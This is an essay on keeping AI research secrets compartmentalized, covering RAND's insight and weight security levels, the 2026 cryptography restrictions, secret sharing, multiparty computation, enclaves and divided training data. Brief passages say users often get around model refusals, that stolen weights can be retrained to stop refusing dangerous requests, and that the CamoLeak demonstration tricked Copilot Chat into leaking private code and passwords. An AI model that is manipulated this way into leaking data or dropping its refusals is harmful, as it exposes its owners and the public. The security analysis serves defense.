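Compartments rely on keeping secrets in separate places. A file about submarines is stored on one network, a file about an informant is stored on another, and each has its own list of readers. Training a model on both files removes this separation, because every document adjusts the same weights. Afterwards, nobody can identify which weights store the information about submarines and restrict access to them.

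A user cleared only for the informant compartment could then ask about submarines, and the model might repeat a passage from the submarine compartment. It might also combine facts from both compartments into a conclusion that appears in neither, which a security officer searching for copied text would miss. The lab can train the model to refuse such questions, but users have often found ways around refusals, so keeping the information out of the model is safer.

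The safe rule is to admit people to a model only if they are on the access list of every compartment whose documents it was trained on. Suppose one compartment has 40 members and another has 60, but only five people belong to both. Only those five may use a model trained on both sets of documents, and adding a third compartment may leave no permitted users.

Separate models avoid the problem but multiply the cost, and each one trains on less data. A cheaper option is to keep secret documents out of training. When a user asks a question, ordinary software finds the documents that this user may read and gives them to the model for that one conversation. Microsoft took roughly this approach in 2024 when it put a version of GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies. The model could read files but didn't learn from them. This helps an analyst with current documents, but the model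 lacks the familiarity with a subject that training on years of reports might give it.

The same thing could happen inside a divided AI project. Labs now use AI to write most of their code. If five research teams work in separate compartments but the project trains its coding assistant on all their code, the assistant becomes an accidental integrator, and a member of any team can ask it how the others solved a problem.

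### The cryptography restrictions of 2026

The NSA's request that OpenAI and Anthropic confine cryptography research to a small team raises several of these difficulties at once. VandeHei reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. The labs told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime.

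*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said Google has also paused such research, bringing it to a near standstill in November. One of them said Anthropic's pause began in October. The NSA is now considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, a first look at significant code-breaking results, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often demands clearances from contractors on secret projects, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

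Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a narrower account in a joint statement on December 5. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They did not mention a pause. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

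An access list for the findings does not fully protect them, because an employee who has never seen the results could ask one of the models that found the weaknesses to look for them again. A wind tunnel used in a secret aircraft program poses no such risk, since it cannot explain the design. The companies seem to recognize the problem, because they are also adding safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

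Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts part of the government's case. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, since defenders may need time to fix a weakness before attackers hear of it. But Goldwasser objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is common in the field. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) likewise argues that stopping researchers from finding flaws could leave businesses, consumers and the government more exposed.

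The discoveries support her doubt about containment. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third, possibly outside the US, could presumably do the same. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A Reuters source worried that foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work because the US government had classified it.

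A compartment could still be worthwhile if it held until people had replaced the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, and many other organizations will surely take longer. Yet one of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If those estimates are even roughly right, the secret would have to last longer than the American lead, although a general lead in AI doesn't predict when a rival will find a particular flaw.

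## Dividing research know-how between teams

A researcher can leak a valuable AI technique just by describing it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the attention mechanism, the core idea of the transformer design behind today's language models. Participants in the authors' workshop said that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The authors saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to guard. A trick that takes two minutes to explain may be worth more than a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, which is harder to steal.

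Many insights also exist in several forms. A training recipe may be in the code, in a design document and in the heads of the people who wrote it, so a thief can get it by breaking into a server, stealing a laptop or persuading one of those people to talk. This is why the authors center their scheme on compartments. A company that can't lock an insight in one place can still limit how many people and machines hold it, and try to keep any one of them from holding everything.

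Twenty experts took part in the RAND team's workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten of them remotely and in their own time. They rated how feasible various attacks were for weak and strong attackers and how well defenses would work, and the team looked for mismatches between the two. Eight experts also gave interviews. The team identified 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at an insight, 38 of which came from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights. The six new ones include former employees, hidden recorders and *elicitation*, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation so that the other person reveals secrets without noticing. The experts thought even an amateur could exploit some of the 44, including careless former employees and exposed passwords.

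Most of these experts worked in security. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so their ratings are probably more reliable on how spies work than on what information researchers can do without. They agreed strongly that protecting insights takes sophisticated compartments, but they based this judgment on experience and past cases, not on a trial in a working lab.

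### Five levels of protection

RAND's *insight security levels* (ISLs) run from 1 to 5, and each is meant to defend against a stronger attacker than the one before. A company at one level keeps all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | What separates the teams |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| ISL2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers' judgment about who needs what |
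| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Codeworded compartments, access lists and monitoring software |
| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys and few or no shared systems |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a system at ISL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. For ISL5, the top level, they say only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the agencies' top-priority operations. To reach ISL5, a company would have to ban remote work on insights, restrict travel and perhaps house some staff on site. The buildings alone could take years to construct and approve.

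### Dr. Chen's question

The paper illustrates the levels with a fictional company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has found a recipe that reaches a given level of ability with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen works on the data team, which is deciding what data to prioritize next. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

If FrontierOrg has almost no security, the researcher messages a colleague on the training team, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. She also downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who gets into any of these employees' accounts obtains an insight worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing, and the company can't tell how many copies exist.

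At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its messages and requires a second proof of identity at login, but it does not restrict access between teams. Dr. Chen opens the training team's files and reads the full recipe. An attacker who takes over her account can do the same, and can read every other team's insights too.

At ISL2 she can't open those files. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends back a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. An attacker who takes over her account gets that summary and the data team's own material, but not the recipe. The system relies on habit, though, so a friendly colleague could still send her the whole recipe to save time.

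At ISL3, the training team's compartment has the codeword ALPINE and the data team's has the codeword SUMMIT, both chosen to reveal nothing about the work. Employees sign a separate secrecy agreement for each compartment they enter. The head of ALPINE must approve Dr. Chen's request before an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary reaches her through a logged channel, and monitoring software raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. An attacker with her account still gets only the summary. If he asks several other compartments for material, the unusual pattern may expose him.

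At ISL4, two ALPINE members have to approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a transfer system decrypts the summary with ALPINE's keys and re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's. Dr. Chen's copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked. When she writes a document that draws on the summary, her operating system labels the new document and restricts where she can send it. These measures work on files, so they wouldn't detect it if she memorized the summary and described it in her own words.

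At this level, an attacker with full control of every SUMMIT server would get the summary, which is on SUMMIT's systems so that Dr. Chen can read it, but no way into ALPINE's own files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that such control "yields nothing about ALPINE", which is a little too strong.

At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request to an administrative office whose staff can see where to send it but aren't cleared for its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary inside their secure building, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then hand it over on a removable drive at a fixed meeting point, and someone wipes the drive afterwards. An attacker who controls her account and everything else in SUMMIT still has only SUMMIT's secrets and the summary. To get the recipe, he has to recruit someone in ALPINE or break into its building.

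From ISL2 upward, Dr. Chen receives roughly the same summary. The higher levels mainly make it harder for her, or someone using her account, to get anything more. They also slow down follow-up questions, which take a couple of messages at ISL2 and a courier at ISL5.

Much therefore depends on what the author puts in the summary. At Oak Ridge, Army officers who didn't understand the physics decided what the staff needed to know, and an ALPINE researcher could make a similar mistake about data. If the recipe works badly with a kind of text that only SUMMIT plans to buy, the researcher may not think to mention it and Dr. Chen may not think to ask. The summary can also reveal too much. Dr. Chen is an expert, and a few precise answers about which data helps might let her guess what the recipe does. Software that looks for suspicious transfers wouldn't flag these answers, because each question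 and answer would be legitimate.

FrontierOrg also has to combine the recipe with the data to train a model. The ISL3 measures include software that assembles the sensitive components only when a job runs and removes access to them afterwards. This leaves fewer complete copies to steal, though the people who administer the software are worthwhile targets for an attacker.

A coding assistant that can read every compartment's code would again bring the separated work together by accident, and an outsider may be able to trick it into revealing that code. The RAND report cites a 2025 demonstration called CamoLeak, in which researchers got GitHub's Copilot Chat to leak code and passwords from private projects. ISL4 bars assistants that send code to outside vendors. Its rule against sharing systems between sensitive compartments should also rule out a single in-house assistant for all of them,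 so each would need its own.

### Inside the labs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues label ISL1 "current best practice" and think many labs already have most of what ISL1 and ISL2 require. They don't say which labs have gone further. The most detailed public account of such a lab is a July 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI, which several other outlets summarized.

OpenAI's staff can work only on projects for which they have specific clearance, a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company used it while developing o1 (codenamed Strawberry), a model that reasons at length before it answers. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint checks and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved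 a connection. It described these measures as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any particular incident.

City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The same person said that OpenAI later gave more people access to the things they needed without giving them access to others.

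The complaint suggests that the early tents were too large. If one tent covers an entire model, a data specialist who needs a single fact about training either does without it or gets access to the whole project. Smaller compartments such as ALPINE and SUMMIT avoid this but create more boundaries, and someone has to write a summary each time a question crosses one.

It's hard to assign OpenAI a RAND level from the outside. Lists of cleared people and project codenames belong to ISL3, while fingerprint checks and isolated systems appear at ISL4. But a company reaches a level only by having all of that level's measures, and the press reports don't cover some of them, such as separate encryption keys.

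Much less is public about other labs. The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek made employees hand over their passports and stopped them from traveling freely outside China. These measures resemble the travel restrictions at ISL5, but they don't show whether DeepSeek's researchers can read one another's work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their findings on cryptography, which shows that both can close off a particular subject, but not how either divides its ordinary research.

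### Secrets in conversation

On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Officials say he wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports. Prosecutors allege that he wrapped a thumb-sized circuit board and a microphone in toilet paper and put them behind a wall-mounted television, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. He pleaded not guilty on November 6.

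Whatever the court decides about him, controls on files can't stop someone from recording conversations. A recorder needs no password, leaves no entry in an access log, and captures whatever people discuss, regardless of compartment. Executives are especially good targets because they hear from every team, much as Los Alamos received information from every site. The RAND report had described this kind of attack in July, noting that recording devices target the places where people discuss insights, such as research reviews and debugging sessions, as well as the places where they store them.

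ISL4 includes some protection. Staff leave personal electronics outside secure areas, sensors scan for hidden radios, and the most sensitive discussions happen in soundproof rooms. But a soundproof room doesn't help if the recorder is already inside, and a radio sensor may miss a device that stores sound without transmitting it. Simply searching the room and controlling who enters might work better. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter the room.

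RAND's experts disagreed about physical security. Some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money. Most of those from the intelligence world thought a company needed them to defend against a hostile state. The discovery at OpenAI supports the second group's concern about microphones, but it is weak evidence for the more expensive measures, such as lining rooms with metal to block radio signals.

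Elicitation is harder to stop than a recorder, because nobody has to break in or carry anything. Researchers go to conferences to talk about their work, and a spy's question may sound just like an interested colleague's. It is often unclear whether an insight is protected or common knowledge in the field, so a researcher may reveal a protected one by accident. Compartments help by limiting what each person can reveal. Training may help too, but ISL5 goes further and forbids any discussion of insights outside approved secure areas, including in private conversation. A company would struggle to enforce that rule on people married to other AI researchers.

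### People who leave and ideas that spread

From ISL2 onward, a company cuts off a departing employee's access, recovers its devices and reminds her of her secrecy agreement. But she still remembers what she learned and may use it at her next job, possibly without realizing that it was a secret.

If Dr. Chen joins a rival, she can describe SUMMIT's data methods and the summary she received, but not ALPINE's recipe. That's an improvement over ISL1, where she could have read everything. But the rival can also hire someone from ALPINE, and the two can combine what they know. At ISL5, people who move between compartments inside the company may have to wait out a cooling-off period. The RAND measures include no such wait for people who leave for a competitor, and California, where several leading American labs are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that would impose one.

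Rivals may also find the same idea themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an insight stays valuable its *shelf life*, which they say can range from weeks to years. Spending years on a building to guard secrets could make sense even if each secret lasts only six months, because the building would also guard later ones. A sponsor should therefore consider how many useful ideas its rivals are missing at any given time. If they are usually missing several, secrecy could maintain a lead even though no single idea stays secret for long.

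Releasing a model can reveal the idea behind it. The RAND authors list the concept of reasoning models among insights that outsiders easily notice and work out. OpenAI's tent could hide that concept only until the company released o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following January. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on OpenAI models' answers, so R1 isn't a clean example of independent discovery. Either way, restricting what employees could discuss at the office no longer protected the basic idea once customers could use o1.

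### The work that crosses compartments

ISL5 bars people in the most sensitive compartments from working in any other. The authors call this "particularly challenging" for AI because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Dr. Chen's question is typical because the best data and the best way to train the model depend on each other.

One of the report's own examples of an insight shows that some of this work could still be done with know-how divided between teams. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of computing power, developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little data. This "Chinchilla" result, named after the model they trained to test it, combines a fact about model design with a fact about data, but to find it the researchers mainly needed to vary the model's size and the quantity of text. The data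 team could have supplied ready-to-use text without revealing its filtering methods.

Other problems don't reduce to a few numbers. If a model suddenly gets worse halfway through training, the cause might be a bad batch of data, a bug in the code, a poor setting or a combination. Someone has to look at all of them together, as the scientists at Los Alamos did when the plutonium gun proved unworkable. An ISL5 project would need a few people with permission to look across compartments when something went wrong, and those people would know much of what the compartments were meant to keep separate.

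A company can reduce the problem by choosing its boundaries well. RAND suggests several, such as separating current capabilities from future research directions, or general techniques from those specific to dangerous capabilities, but doesn't rank them. Separating general from dangerous techniques looks less disruptive than separating data from training, because a team improving a model's general abilities can probably do most of its work without knowing how a colleague tests it on biological weapons. It would also protect less, since everyone working on the general techniques would still have access to all of them.

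The experts disagreed most about measures like these, which would hurt productivity. Both sides accepted that strong security would be expensive and that weaker measures wouldn't stop a determined state, but they differed over whether the secrets were worth the expense. Only one participant was counted as an AI research expert, so the workshop was poorly placed to settle that question, and the RAND authors leave the decision to each company.

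The levels are also meant for a single company defending itself against thieves, so even ISL5 leaves FrontierOrg with the complete capability. If a sponsor gave ALPINE and SUMMIT to different firms, the summary meant for Dr. Chen would go to a competitor. ALPINE's firm would want to put less in the summary, leaving Dr. Chen with less to work with.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce it, even if nobody leaks them. A company therefore has to secure its weights before the insight levels can work.

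## Why a finished model is hard to divide

Suppose FrontierOrg, the fictional company with the ALPINE and SUMMIT compartments, has kept its training recipe and its data perfectly separate. The training run still uses both, and the finished weights combine the work of ALPINE, SUMMIT and everyone who wrote post-training tasks. Nobody can remove SUMMIT's contribution afterward, just as nobody can remove secret documents from a model trained on them, so anyone who obtains the weights has the combined work of all these people.

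The file is also easy to move. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 100 megabits per second would copy it in about 22 hours, a 1-gigabit link in about 2 hours and 13 minutes, and a 100-gigabit data-center link in 80 seconds.

A thief may not need to copy the whole terabyte. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) pointed out that models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to four bits, which halves the file. Many large models also contain specialized sections called experts, and RAND thought that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous abilities. A quarter of the rounded file is 125 gigabytes, which the 1-gigabit link could copy in under 17 minutes.

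Running the model properly takes all the weights. To produce one token (a word or part of one), the software passes numbers through every layer of the model in turn, and each layer has its own weights. A model with experts may use only a few experts for one token, but the next token may need others, so the operator keeps all the experts in memory. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least eight.

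No single chip holds the whole model, but one operator controls all eight chips. The operator could put half of the layers in another firm's building, much as some experimental training runs spread shards over several parties. Every token would then have to travel between the buildings, and a fault at either one would stop the service. Companies normally put a complete working copy in each serving cluster instead, and a popular model may have many clusters.

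### What a thief gets

A thief with enough chips can run a stolen model immediately and train it further, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests. In 2024 RAND cited estimates that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from how the weights are arranged.

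Someone who obtains only a model's weights doesn't get the training recipe, apart from any techniques the weights reveal, so he would still have to do much of the research to build a better model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an insight can be more valuable than any single model, because it can improve every model its owner builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A thief who stole the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but with chips, data and engineers he could have made each of his later models much more useful. A criminal group with a few dozen chips would therefore probably prefer to steal weights, while a rival lab might prefer the insight.

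### Splitting the file

The simplest way to divide a model is to cut up the file that holds its weights. If three firms each hold a third, none can run the full model. But each firm still has real weights, which may be worth something, and if one firm loses its piece, the model is gone.

*Secret sharing* solves both problems. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the best-known scheme in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 5, and the sponsor wants any two of three firms to be able to recover it. The sponsor uses a clock numbered from 0 to 10, on which 0 follows 10. It picks a random step size, say 3, and moves forward from 5. The first step lands on 8, which goes to firm A. The second lands on 0, which goes to firm B, and the third lands on 3, which goes to firm C. In algebra, share number *x* is the remainder when 5 + 3*x* is divided by 11.

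If A and B compare shares, they see that getting from 8 to 0 takes a step of 3. They go back one step from 8 and find the secret, 5. Firm A alone knows only that the secret plus some unknown step makes 8. The secret could be 5 with a step of 3, 6 with a step of 2, or any other number on the clock with a matching step, so A's share reveals nothing about the secret. A sponsor that wants to require three firms instead of two can replace this straight line with a curve.

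A computer could do the same for each of a trillion weights, using a bigger clock. Each share would be as large as the original file, so the three firms would store three terabytes between them, which is affordable. But A's shares look like random numbers, and a server that loaded them as weights would produce nonsense. To run the model, two firms normally have to send their shares to one machine, which rebuilds the weights and then has the complete model. Secret sharing works well for a backup copy, but it doesn't keep a model divided while it's running.

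### Computing on the shares

*Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties run a model without putting its weights back together. Some steps are easy. Suppose a weight of 6 is split between two firms as 2 and 4. (Real systems use random numbers that wrap around at a large value, as hours do on a clock, so that nothing about the weight can be learned from one share alone.) To multiply the weight by 5, each firm multiplies its own share by 5. The results, 10 and 20, add up to the correct answer of 30, and neither firm has seen the 6.

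Other steps can't be done separately, such as the step in many models that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the true value is −3, split into shares of 10 for A and −13 for B. If each firm applies the rule to its own share, A keeps 10 and B gets 0, for a total of 10 instead of the correct 0. Neither firm can tell from its own share whether the true value is negative, so they have to exchange messages that let them finish the step without revealing the value.

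*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes one way to do this. Before the run, a trusted dealer picks a random number, called the mask, and gives each firm a share of it along with a key. The firms add the mask to the hidden value and reveal only the total, which looks random. Each firm then uses its key to turn that total into a share of the answer. Using the same mask for two values would reveal the difference between them, so the dealer has to supply new masks and keys every time the model runs. FuseFSS is 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier system of its type, but it normally treats the weights as public and hides only the user's prompt. A sponsor would need to hide the weights as well, which adds overhead.

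The approach is still far too slow for a frontier model. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, the first such system to run a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per token with three parties. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. A single unprotected AI chip can produce dozens of tokens per second with a model of that size, so PUMA was roughly 10,000 times slower.

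Newer systems are faster, but it's hard to say by how much. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems that use multiparty computation, encryption or both, and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had directly comparable results. The other pairs differed in things like hardware, what they hid and whether they counted preparation time. The largest model run with standard protection had 13 billion weights, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. The paper projected that a model with 70 billion weights would need minutes to hours for each token.

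The parties also have to be kept from colluding, because if enough firms pool their shares, they can reconstruct the model, and competing AI labs would have a strong reason to try. Most of these systems assume that each party follows the procedure and tries to learn only what it can from the messages it receives. Protecting against a firm that breaks the procedure takes even more computing time.

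The alternatives have drawbacks. Homomorphic encryption lets one machine calculate with encrypted numbers without a partner, but according to a review that Das and colleagues cite, it is roughly ten thousand times slower than ordinary computing. They also mention methods that need less computation and disguise a model's weights by shuffling them, but note an attack that recovered the weights.

This is unfortunate because multiparty computation is the only one of these methods that gives a sponsor exactly what it wants. No firm would ever have the weights, and a firm whose share was essential could stop the model from running by refusing to take part.

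### Enclaves and split keys

An *enclave* is a protected area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. Using an enclave to protect a model still puts the whole model in one place.

Suppose a lab wants a cloud company to serve its model without getting a copy. The lab sends the company the encrypted weights, and the company starts an agreed program inside an enclave. The chip then produces a signed statement identifying the hardware and the software running on it, a process called attestation. If the statement is correct, the lab sends the decryption key to the enclave, where the program decrypts the weights and sends out only the model's answers.

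The key is only a few dozen bytes long, so the lab can easily divide it with Shamir's scheme. The lab, the sponsor and an outside trustee could each hold a share, and any two shares would unlock the model. The enclave would combine the shares, so none of the three would ever have the whole key. This *split key* controls when and where the model can start. But it's useless if the lab kept an unencrypted copy from the training run, so the sponsor would have to control the weights from the start of training.

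Enclaves slow a model far less than multiparty computation does. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an overhead of 11.2 to 38.3 percent in one test of the H200's protected mode, with less overhead for longer inputs. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a system, PipeLLM, that kept the loss of speed below 20 percent for models with 13 to 175 billion weights. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that small models ran about 14 times slower in an enclave on an ordinary processor than on an unprotected AI chip, but most of that slowdown came from the processor, which was 13 times slower than the chip even without the enclave.

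The lab no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators, but it has to trust the chip maker, which builds into the chip the identity that attestation relies on. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on an enclave in the computer's main processor for some of their protection, so a lab using them has to trust that processor's maker too.

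Commercial chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. This is a serious gap for a sponsor that distrusts the firm running the model, because that firm has the chips in its building and can take them apart.

The program inside the enclave also has to be secure. RAND gives the example of code that reads out one weight on request. It never copies the file, but someone who runs it enough times can get every weight. Even if the enclave were perfect, the cloud company could still use the model by sending it prompts, so the sponsor would have to control who can send prompts as well as who can see the weights.

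### Guarding the weights in one place

Most plans for protecting weights rely on keeping complete copies in a few places and making it hard for anyone to take one out, rather than on dividing the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five *security levels* (SLs) for weights, and later based its insight levels on them. Both scales are cumulative and use the same five classes of attacker.

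| Level | Main protections for the weights |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic encryption, access controls and a log of who used the file |
| SL2 | Storage on servers only, with stronger encryption |
| SL3 | A few central copies, behind software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, and enclaves where available |
| SL5 | A network with no outside connection, or sealed devices that run the model but can't release it |

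Some labs may not yet fully meet even SL2. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, though she expected labs to move them into data centers.

Limiting outgoing data slows theft because the weights are a large file. One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a server that lets researchers run their own code on the weights but sends out no more than 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, sending out a terabyte would take about 285 years. For SL4, RAND suggested limiting the total data sent over all of a protected site's connections to about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. Stealing the full terabyte would then take 20 years, but perhaps only two if a tenth of it were enough for the thief.

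For a one-terabyte model, the 5 percent limit is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 17 million pages of text. That may be plenty for a research team, but a popular chatbot could use it up in a day. RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly hurt legitimate use. The limits also don't stop someone from training another model on the answers.

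Guarding the weights also depends on *two-person access*, so nobody can do anything sensitive alone. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each new copy of the weights, and no more than 20 people can make one. Some of the experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless a company cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

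RAND chose guarding for practical reasons. Its weight levels, like the insight levels, are for a company defending itself against thieves. Weights also suit guarding because the file is large enough for a company to notice or block a copy on its way out, and most staff can work through software that never shows them the file. An engineer could memorize the architecture and leave with it. RAND's experts also strongly favored enclaves, but in mid-2024 RAND didn't consider the versions for AI chips ready for production.

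The 2026 draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues would concentrate the weights even more. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the leading labs and wants the labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", meaning isolated networks, not protected areas of a chip. Each enclave would be inside a single building and have no direct network link to any other enclave. Staff would move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. The surrounding network would have no outside connections either, so a lab couldn't sell public access to a model there. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that uses its best model to do AI research, which they expect to be worth more than selling access to it.

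Two-person access can stop one dishonest employee from copying a finished model, but it doesn't protect the model from a lab that employs both people, because their boss can tell them to make a copy. A sponsor that wants to keep the complete capability from every performer could require one of the two to be its own employee. It could also hold an essential share of a split key, which Thiergart and colleagues suggest as a way to enforce two-person approval. The lab would then store the encrypted weights on site but need the sponsor's help to unlock them.

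The sealed device RAND describes at SL5 would go further. This tamperproof box would store the weights, run the model and allow limited further training, but have no way to output the weights. A model in such a box would be more like the restaurant's bottled sauce, which a buyer can use without being able to make more. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps in today's chips and urge labs to press manufacturers early for better protection, because new security features take years to develop.

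## Dividing the training data

Labs already divide much of their data work among outside performers. A lab that wants its model to get better at preparing tax returns may pay a vendor to hire accountants, who write questions, good answers and rules for grading answers. The accountants see their own tasks and the vendor sees the whole order, but neither needs the model's weights.

The vendor can still learn a good deal from an order like this. The subject and difficulty suggest which skills the lab thinks its model lacks, and the marking rules show what the lab counts as a good answer. If the lab later orders ten times as many tax questions, the first batch probably helped. The vendor can't see how the lab mixes these tasks with other data, but it may work for several rival labs and can then compare their orders, which no lab can do.

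Vendors have not always guarded this information well. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the 85 documents included at least seven confidential Google manuals. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale sued its competitor Mercor that September, alleging that a former executive had copied over 100 confidential files, some about Scale's plans for a big client, and passed them to Mercor.

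Hackers then got into Mercor itself, apparently through compromised updates to LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to AI models, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. Meta paused its work with the company, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. According to The Next Web (2026), one breach at a shared supplier can expose several competitors at once, and the possible exposure of the labs' training methods was more worrying than that of the data, because rivals can replicate a dataset more easily than a training method. In early April 2026, the labs were still working out what they might have lost.

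A sponsor could spread its orders over several vendors, as the Manhattan Project's plant managers did with raw materials, and forbid them to work for rivals. That would limit what each vendor can infer. It wouldn't help with data that the owner can't hand over, such as a hospital's patient records.

### Training experts separately

An owner of such data could keep it and do part of the training itself. The main method uses a model with several experts and a *router*, a small component that chooses which experts process each token.

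In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Meta's Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then combined the copies and the original into one model with four experts. They did this to reduce communication between chips, not to keep secrets. They finished by training the combined model on 80 billion tokens drawn from all the datasets, which requires somebody to hold everyone's data.

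In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) found a way to leave it out. They work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory that acted as every participant in the experiment. Seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, stood in for private ones.

Ai2 first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy. Every layer of the model has an attention part, which relates the words of a text to one another, and a feedforward part, which processes each token further. The owner duplicates the feedforward parts, freezes the original model and trains only the duplicates, on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The trained duplicates form a new expert. Because every expert learns to work alongside the same frozen model, it is easier to combine experts from owners who have had no contact with one another.

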